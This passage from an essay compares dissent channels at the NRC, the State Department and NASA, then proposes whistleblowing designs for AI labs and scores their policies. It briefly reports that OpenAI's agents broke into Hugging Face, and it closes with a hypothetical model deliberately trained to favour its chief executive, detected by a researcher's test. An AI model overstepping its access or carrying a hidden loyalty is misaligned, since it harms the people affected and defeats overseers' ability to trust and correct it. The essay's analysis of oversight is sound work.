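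Pressure has since grown to reduce the time and effort these processes take. Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, drew on a workshop of former NRC officials and recommended that the effort spent on a dissent depend on its importance to safety. Their employer, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, wants the agency to license new reactors faster. In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for deciding a differing opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21 (*NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, Nuclear News, 2026). The agency now ranks each dissent by its importance to safety and frees the reviewers from other work.

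A panel may need more than a month to understand an earthquake fault, though Peck would surely have preferred an answer that quickly. The official who ranks a dissent as minor could also be wrong. The NRC had tried the new timetable on only two cases, both about drafts.

A formal dissent that fails can still be useful to others because, unlike a spoken objection, it leaves a record they can request. In September 2026 two senior Democrats in Congress, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, demanded every formal dissent that staff had filed against the NRC's current overhaul of its rules, together with management's replies. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published their letter.

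### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, when many American diplomats opposed the Vietnam War. A diplomat who disagrees with a policy sends a message to the Policy Planning Staff, the secretary of state's strategists. The staff has handled these messages since the beginning, according to the National Archives' *The Dissent Channel of the Department of State* (2017). It passes each message to the secretary and other senior officials and prepares a reply. The department's rules call for an acknowledgement within two working days and normally a full answer within 30 to 60. Unlike at the NRC, no independent panel examines the dissent.

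The channel has carried almost nine messages a year on average, with a record of 33 in 1977, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023). The Foreign Service Journal (2005) reported that only a handful of people had written messages that year, and took this as a sign that people were reluctant to contradict the administration.

Messages sent through the State Department's Dissent Channel are not always about grand subjects. In 1974 a diplomat in Honduras complained of "blatantly illegal" requests from Congress, including one to smuggle gemstones in the diplomatic pouch, according to History News Network's *Department of State’s Dissent Channel Revealed*.

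Messages that changed a policy at once are hard to find. In the early 1990s diplomats used the channel to protest against American inaction in Bosnia, and some writers credit them with helping bring about the 1995 peace agreement. By then, though, the massacre at Srebrenica had given the government a much stronger reason to act. The journal's 2023 article claims only that strong dissents have influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later.

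The best-known failure is the January 2017 Dissent Channel message against President Trump's travel ban, which barred citizens of seven mostly Muslim countries from entering the United States. About 1,000 people signed it, by far the most in the channel's history, according to The Nation's *The History of the State Department’s Dissent Channel*. They argued that shutting out more than 200 million legitimate travellers wouldn't make the country safer. The administration didn't change its mind. Federal courts blocked the first ban, and the Supreme Court upheld a later version in 2018.

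According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), the department has a duty to protect dissenters from reprisal, and its inspector general investigates improprieties. But Sean Spicer, the White House press secretary, said that officials who objected to the ban "should either get with the program or they can go". No survey of the channel's users like the NRC's appears to have been published, so it is unknown how many suffered for what they wrote.

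### NASA after *Columbia*

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had struck a wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. Investigators blamed NASA's culture as well as the foam.

NASA now lets any team member who can't accept a decision on an important matter declare a formal dissent. The two sides write a joint paper setting out the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. This is sensible because it stops a manager from summarising an engineer's objection in a misleading way. They take the paper to the next level of management, which must give its decision in writing. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal as far as the head of NASA. Engineering and safety staff also have a chain of command separate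 from the managers responsible for a project's budget and schedule.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded that the shuttle *Discovery* wasn't ready to fly, because foam might again come loose. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They chose not to fight the decision further because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight went safely.

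In February 2009 doubts about a fuel valve had more effect. Engineers and managers argued for over 13 hours at a review and then postponed *Discovery*'s next launch, which took place in March. They disagreed openly rather than through a formal appeal, which suggests that an appeal procedure matters less than whether people can object before an appeal is needed.

NASA seems to know little about how well its procedure works. According to Harrison, it measured the procedure's performance only through questions in safety culture surveys, and it doesn't appear to publish figures on the procedure's use. A consultants' survey in 2004 found that staff still weren't fully comfortable raising safety concerns with management. In July 2025 nearly 300 current and former employees published a protest against budget cuts and other changes, and many withheld their names.

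### Whether good channels reduce leaks

The usual argument is that people who get a fair hearing internally have less reason to take their concerns outside. The NRC's study of reprisal warns that employees who are afraid to speak internally may turn to Congress, interest groups or the media. The whistleblowers who went outside after an internal report failed fit this account. But nobody appears to have compared leaks at similar organisations with and without a good reporting channel.

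In their 2018 summary of the largest data set, Stubben and Welch reported no association between heavy use of internal reporting systems and the number of reports to outside regulators. This doesn't support the idea that hotlines keep complaints inside, since companies that used them more should then have had fewer outside reports. The finding isn't decisive, because a company with more problems might have more reports of both kinds, and a report to a regulator isn't the same as a leak.

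The travel-ban message is a harder test, because staff used the channel and somebody leaked the message anyway. Newspapers had a draft before the signatories formally submitted it, so no reply from the secretary could have prevented the leak. The number of signatories alone made a leak likely. If each of 1,000 signatories had independently had only a 0.3 per cent chance of passing on the text, there would have been a 95 per cent chance that at least one did, compared with under 1 per cent for three signatories.

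Some of the signatories may also have wanted the public to know that so many diplomats objected, and a confidential channel can't make that public. The National Security Archive's *2021 Documents in Review* (2021) records that in January 2021 another dissent message, about the attack on the Capitol, was public within a week. By contrast, dozens of early messages became public only decades later, after a lawsuit. The channel seems able to keep a small group's objection private, but not a mass protest during a political crisis.

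At the NRC, delay and secrecy probably made matters worse. Peck had asked the agency to publish his opinion, but it hadn't, according to Friends of the Earth's *Diablo Canyon secret document details federal safety alarm* (2014). The Associated Press obtained the opinion in August 2014, 13 months after he filed it. Internal NRC emails show the case was still open. Whoever leaked the opinion may have given up on getting an answer, or may have wanted to influence it.

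The study of reprisal also leaked. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC, requested a copy and received one with figures blacked out. Someone then sent him the missing page. He also wrote that in every year but one, more NRC staff had contacted him than workers from all the country's nuclear plants combined. He is only one contact, and NRC staff may have been more likely to know of him. Still, NRC staff kept talking to outsiders even though the agency had offered formal channels for dissent for decades.

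A reporting channel could reduce leaks even if some still occur, because there might have been more without it. To test this, a large organisation could introduce a new channel in some divisions a year before the others and compare unauthorised disclosures. It would have to include untraced leaks and avoid counting lawful reports to a regulator as failures.

A leaked memo does far less harm than a leaked model, so an AI lab might accept several leaked memos if the same channel stopped one frightened employee from releasing a model. The three agencies' records can't show whether a channel would prevent such a release, because their dissenters were trying to change a decision, and publishing what they had written could help.

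## Designing channels for dissent in an AI lab

A dissent channel is a formal way for staff to object to a decision, and it requires that they receive an answer. Most companies design theirs assuming that senior leaders want to hear about wrongdoing below them. An insider who considers releasing a model on grounds of conscience usually suspects those leaders, so the channel is useful to that insider only if it still works when the chief executive wants to suppress the report.

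### Who may report, and about what

Limiting a channel to current employees keeps the number of reports manageable, but it excludes contractors and outside testers, who also see how models behave, and former staff, who can speak more freely because they have no job to lose. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), issued in January, is open to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It includes former staff, job applicants and shareholders only where EU law requires it. A wider channel attracts more mistaken and malicious reports, so someone has to screen them.

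The lab must also decide whether staff may report only broken rules or any serious danger. A report of a broken rule gives investigators a clear question to answer, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers involve no broken rule. OpenAI accepts both kinds of report. It investigates "misconduct", which includes intentional breaches of its AI safety policies. For an "AI safety concern", its compliance team checks whether "the right decision makers" have enough information, and OpenAI says this isn't a formal investigation.

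A review that checks only whether the right decision makers knew the facts and made the decision is sensible when colleagues honestly disagree about a test result. It fails when those decision makers are the suspects, because they could pass the review even if they had done wrong. A lab could avoid this by treating any claim that a leader has hidden something as a report of misconduct, whatever the employee called it.

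Anthropic has published only part of its whistleblowing policy. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the published part covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. Other misconduct falls under policies that outsiders can't read.

### Anonymity

Investigators work fastest when they know who made a report and can ask that person questions. Confidential reporting, in which only the recipient knows the reporter's name, keeps that advantage, but the reporter has to trust the recipient to keep the name secret. Fully anonymous reporting removes the need for that trust, but investigators may be unable to act on a vague report if they can't ask follow-up questions. The best compromise is a system that lets investigators and an anonymous reporter exchange messages.

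According to OpenAI's policy, its Integrity Line allows two-way anonymous contact. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which scores labs' policies on 29 points, gives Anthropic full marks for this feature but gives OpenAI zero out of ten, apparently by mistake.

Software can't keep a report anonymous if its content identifies the author. When only four people have seen a test result, the accused has at least a one-in-four chance of guessing who reported it. Investigators can reduce this risk by collecting the same evidence from several teams and calling it a routine check.

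Staff also have to know about the channel and trust it. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page that asks labs to publish their policies, reports that many insiders didn't know or understand their employer's system, and that some suspected it was a trap. One former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken whistleblowing training. A lab can avoid this by training everyone. It could also hand out a plain guide to the law, such as the one for lab staff in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

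### Who receives a report about the leaders

A line manager is the easiest person to approach and often the best placed to fix a small problem. Compliance and legal departments have more experience with investigations, but they answer to the executives. A report about the executives should go to someone whose job and pay they don't control.

OpenAI sends reports to its compliance team, which may tell the board's audit committee if the allegations are serious. After establishing the facts, the investigator agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that the policy has no separate path for accusations against senior leaders. The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI full marks for having such a path, perhaps because it also counts companies' survey answers. If this path exists, an employee who had only the policy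 wouldn't know how to use it.

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff reports usually go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. If a report concerns that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. This is a real safeguard, but the board member could also be an executive. In December 2025, according to AIWI, reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. She sits on the board and is the chief executive's sister, so the same arrangement would be a poor way to handle a complaint about him.

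California's SB 53 requires large developers to tell their officers and directors about internal reports every quarter, but lets them leave out any officer or director whom a report accuses. A stronger rule would also exclude that person's subordinates and relatives, and would send each report to two independent recipients. If each had a 30 per cent chance of burying a report, and they acted independently, the chance that both would bury it would be 9 per cent. However, adding a second recipient also adds a person who could leak the report.

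### Deadlines, investigation and appeal

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it sets no deadline for reviewing a safety concern. Anthropic commits to investigating "promptly".

A short deadline can produce a shallow investigation, but labs replace their models every few months, so a long investigation might end after everyone has stopped using the model in dispute. The nuclear regulator's old process, for example, could take ten months with an appeal. A lab can set separate deadlines for acknowledging a report, preserving the evidence and reaching a decision. What happens if the lab misses a deadline matters even more. The Future of Life Institute's survey included an option for companies to commit to letting staff go to regulators or other outsiders in that case, but no company's recorded answer chose it.

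The lab's own engineers would investigate a complaint fastest because they know its systems, but they may depend on the accused for promotion. An outside firm is slower but more independent, though it will want the lab's business again. The board committee could therefore appoint an outside lead investigator and choose a few engineers from other teams to help.

An employee who reports a concern should receive a written answer with the facts, the reasons for the decision and any question the investigators couldn't settle. The company's lawyers may prefer an oral answer in case of a later lawsuit, but it gives the employee almost nothing to appeal against. AIWI points out that OpenAI doesn't rule out claiming legal privilege over its discussions of a report, which could keep those discussions out of a retaliation case.

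An appeal lets somebody new correct a mistake. To stop people from reopening every lost argument, the lab could accept appeals only on the basis of new evidence or a flaw in the procedure. The Future of Life Institute gives Google half marks for its appeal process and every other lab zero. If a board committee made the first decision, nobody inside the company may be senior enough to overrule it, so the appeal would have to go to an outsider such as a retired judge. At Anthropic, a possible candidate is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can choose most of the company's directors. The trust can ask for outside review of the company's risk reports, but Anthropic's rules on reports of noncompliance give it no part in hearing them.

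### Protection afterwards and published figures

AIWI cites two figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). About 75 per cent of the SEC's successful whistleblowers first reported inside their company, and people who had done so accounted for 95 per cent of the retaliation cases it documented. These figures describe different groups, so they don't show how much more likely internal reporters are to suffer retaliation. An employer can also hardly punish someone for a report it never hears about. Still, reporting internally clearly has risks, so the channel has to offer something in return.

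Most labs forbid retaliation in some form, but AIWI warns that an internal policy may not create an enforceable right. A lab that intends to keep its promise can write it into employment contracts.

After some investigations, such as those into harassment or retaliation, OpenAI may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days later. Pay reviews and promotions happen only once or twice a year, so a check that early would miss much of the less obvious retaliation. The Future of Life Institute's standard is 12 months of monitoring, and no lab earns a point for it. A stronger protection is to require someone outside the reporter's chain of command to approve any dismissal or demotion for a year or two after the report. Poor performers might file reports to protect themselves, so this person must be able to approve a justified dismissal quickly.

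Published figures would let staff judge the channel before they need it. The AIWI campaign asks for the number of reports and their outcomes, the share that were anonymous, complaints of retaliation, and how many reporters later left. In a 2024 study that it cites, 54 per cent of some 70 Dutch companies published statistics about whistleblowing. Microsoft publishes them every year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to, although Anthropic gives its board quarterly updates. In a small lab, a line such as "one complaint about training in April" could identify the person who complained, so the lab might have to publish ranges, or wait a year before publishing. A low number of reports could mean that staff are afraid to make them, as at the nuclear regulator, so the lab should survey its staff too. The Future of Life Institute looks for an anonymous survey in which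 at least 70 per cent agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

### Who can check on the leaders

| Body | What it can see | What it can do | How leaders could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Anything the company holds, if it insists | Stop a release, order an investigation, suspend an executive | Choose friendly members and control their information |
| Internal audit | Training records and approvals | Compare the company's conduct with its rules and tell the board | Cut its budget or put it under the accused |
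| External evaluator | The model's behaviour, and whatever else the lab shares | Test the allegation and perhaps publish the result | Limit its time, data or choice of model |
| Regulator | What staff send it, and what the law lets it demand | Investigate, fine the company or sue | Use political influence, or argue that no law applies |
| Outside lawyer | What the client may lawfully show | Advise the client and approach the authorities | Threaten to sue, or outspend the client |

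A board committee has the most power on paper. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after almost all the staff threatened to leave. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. Directors also rely on executives for information. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to ask when the board's safety committee had learned of it and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI's leaders to give up their power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives.

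Internal auditors check whether a company follows its own rules. They don't wait for a complaint, so they might find a secretly altered model that no researcher had noticed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the published safety rules of 12 AI companies and gave seven of them zero for the involvement of internal audit. The scores reflect written commitments, so some of these companies may do more than they publish.

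An honest external evaluator can still miss a problem if the lab decides what the evaluator sees. Blumenthal's letter cites a New York Times report that OpenAI gave the organisations investigating the Hugging Face incident only one week of data. Other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left on an abandoned German website over several weeks. An evaluator should at least be free to tell the public what it wasn't allowed to examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement with OpenAI that includes this right.

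A regulator is the natural recipient of an insider's concerns when a lab's leaders control everyone inside it. But the regulator needs a law to enforce and people who can understand the evidence. If the government is part of the plot, the only independent regulator may be in another country.

The company's lawyers represent the company, so an employee who wants confidential advice needs an outside lawyer. A lawyer probably can't tell whether a strange test result is cause for concern, but AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion that lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information.

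### The labs' policies in late 2026

The scores out of ten come from the Future of Life Institute, which collected its evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | What it has published | Route for reports about leaders | Deadlines | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its safety rules | A board member, if the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer | None fixed | 5.7 |
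| Google DeepMind | No full policy. Google's code of conduct describes some channels | Yes, according to the institute | Almost none | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | A full 13-page policy | The institute and AIWI disagree | Two business days, then 30 days, for misconduct | 5.4 |
| Meta | A harassment policy and code of conduct. Its whistleblower policy is not public | None found | None found | 4.7 |
| xAI | No policy | None found | None found | 1.0 |
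| Microsoft | Yearly statistics | Not assessed | Not assessed | None |

The top three scores are too close to rank the companies. Google's score is as high as the others partly because the institute accepts survey answers about a policy that outsiders can't check. OpenAI's two doubtful marks, for two-way contact and for reports about leaders, carry equal weight, so reversing both wouldn't change its total.

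Whether a lab has published its whistleblowing policy is a better guide than the totals. OpenAI first published one in 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. AIWI calls the 2026 version the most comprehensive of any frontier lab's, and finds that it at least partly addresses eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. Anthropic published its policy in December 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI acknowledged having a policy that it hadn't made public. Meta is writing a new procedure for AI risks, but plans to send every report to its chief AI officer, among others, which would be a serious flaw if the report were about that officer.

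### Rules for talking to external evaluators

The safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, though the company says its policies were already clear. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that had seemed normal a month earlier was now grounds for dismissal, everyone was "left guessing where the line is".

AI companies have serious reasons for confidentiality. OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it forbids except where the law protects the disclosure, because its technology affects national security. An evaluator may work for several competing labs. Details of a security incident could also help attackers or expose customers, and an employee in an internal argument may give outsiders a one-sided account.

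A lab that invites an evaluator has already decided to let some outsiders see its secrets, and evaluators can keep those secrets safe. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

OpenAI's published policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, so whether an employee can safely report a concern outside the company depends on what counts as authorised. Months before the dismissals, the Future of Life Institute had given OpenAI a score of zero for protecting people who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, while Anthropic and Google got full marks.

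Workable rules could name the evaluators and the staff who may talk to them, then specify what those staff may share freely, what they may share if they record it, and what they may share only with approval. Someone outside the product teams would decide unclear cases within a day or two. New rules would apply only to later conversations, and a first mistake in good faith would bring a warning. Staff could speak to the evaluators without a manager present. The record of conversations would be sensitive, because executives could use it to find out who had complained.

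On 16 November OpenAI announced that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Altman had promised outsiders the same access as employees. NPR found that many researchers thought the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but praised the choice of organisations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do it.

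Apollo and Transluce will study how models behave, and neither has announced a plan to examine executives' conduct. But employees with concerns will have independent experts in the same building, so clear rules about talking to them are more urgent.

### Leaving the company and refusing a project

A lab can undermine a good channel for dissent with the agreements it asks departing staff to sign. Anthropic has promised that its non-disparagement agreements will not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the agreement exists. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it uses such agreements only where both sides accept the restriction, and that its confidentiality clauses allow reports to regulators. Meta, by contrast, obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from criticising the company or promoting her memoir about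 it, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

Even without such a clause, staff may stay silent to protect the value of their shares. Staff at a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, so it could punish critics by leaving them out. The share agreement should give former staff the same right to sell as current staff. It could also let shares continue to vest while an independent person decides whether a dismissal was retaliation. This would cost the lab money when the claim of retaliation is weak, but it would remove one of the strongest reasons to stay silent.

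A right to refuse a project helps people who don't want to take part in it but can't prove it is wrong. OpenAI protects staff who refuse to participate in misconduct, and California law protects employees who refuse to break the law. Neither covers an engineer who objects to a lawful weapons contract. In Britain, a former Google DeepMind engineer has brought a claim alleging that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account.

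A lab could let staff transfer out of certain kinds of work, such as weapons or surveillance, with no loss of pay. The objectors would no longer be complicit, and the board could learn something from the number of transfers. But the lab might give the project to people with fewer scruples, and those left on it would be less likely to object if it became illegal. The right to transfer is also of little use if staff don't know what a project is for, so the lab would have to tell them before they join.

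### How security affects dissent

Tighter security on model weights makes an unauthorised release harder. This should prevent more harm than it causes, because insiders who sincerely believe they have found a conspiracy are probably wrong much more often than they are right. But it also leaves dissenters more dependent on the official channel, and if fewer people can see sensitive information, there are fewer potential witnesses to wrongdoing.

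Anthropic made such a trade in July 2026. It had promised to share complete risk reports with all regular-clearance staff. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, while the others receive a version with minimal redactions. It explained that some of the material was highly sensitive and that the company was growing.

Suppose each reader of a report has a 1 per cent chance of noticing a hidden problem and reporting it. With 200 independent readers, the chance that at least one reports it is 87 per cent, but with 20 it is 18 per cent. A lab that restricts information further should therefore make sure that some of the remaining readers, such as internal auditors or an external evaluator, don't work for the people who decide on the restrictions. It should also prevent the teams that look for leaks from seeing who uses the dissent channel.

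### One report under a weak design and a strong one

Suppose a researcher at a private lab in California is testing a model that the lab will soon supply to government departments. She invents 50 disputes between the chief executive and the board and asks the model who is right. It sides with the executive in 41 of them. When she replaces the executive's name with a made-up one, it sides with the executive in only 26. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it might have an innocent cause, such as training data full of flattering news articles. She can't see the training records. The lab has assured its customers that the model has no hidden loyalties, so if somebody deliberately trained it to favor the executive, the lab may have broken the law. She files a report on Monday 1 March 2027.

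Under the weak design, her report goes to the head of safety, who works for the chief executive and asks him for comment on 3 March. Only four people worked on the test, so the chief executive soon guesses who wrote the report. On 15 March a reorganisation moves her to another team, and she can no longer use the model. The policy sets no deadline, and when she asks for news on 12 April, a company lawyer tells her the matter is closed and the reasons are confidential. A week later the lab delivers the model to its first government customer. On 10 May she hires her own lawyer, who writes to the state attorney general on 17 May. By then eleven weeks have passed, the lab has replaced the version she tested, and she has only her memory of the results. Someone in her position who could still reach the weights might be tempted to release them.

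Under the strong design, she marks the report as concerning a senior leader. An outside hotline company sends it to the chair of a board committee that includes no executives, and to a law firm that does no other work for the lab. The chair acknowledges it on 3 March. Internal auditors preserve the training records of the last five models, as they do at irregular intervals, so this does not identify her. On 8 March the committee postpones the delivery for further tests and brings in an external evaluator, whose contract guarantees access to the model and the records.

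On 31 March she receives a written update saying that the evaluator has reproduced her result. Three weeks later the evaluator traces the effect to a small batch of training examples that nobody had approved. On 30 April the committee tells her that it has suspended the chief executive and informed the attorney general and the customers. Until March 2029, nobody can dismiss or demote her without an independent person's consent. If the evaluator had traced the effect to flattering news articles instead, she would have received that explanation with the evidence, and one delivery would have been delayed by about six weeks.

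The chief executive might also control the committee. The law firm therefore has instructions to send the report to the attorney general if the committee hasn't secured the evidence by 8 March, or hasn't reached a written decision by 30 April. The firm must also tell the attorney general if the board dismisses it. A committee that did nothing would be exposed within a week, but one that pretended to investigate could delay this until the end of April. The researcher could go directly to the attorney general at any time.

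The lab has to adopt this design while its leaders have nothing to hide, because an executive who already planned to corrupt a model would never agree to it. The lab also has to make the design hard to repeal. Government customers could help by writing the channel into their contracts, so that the lab couldn't abolish it without telling them.
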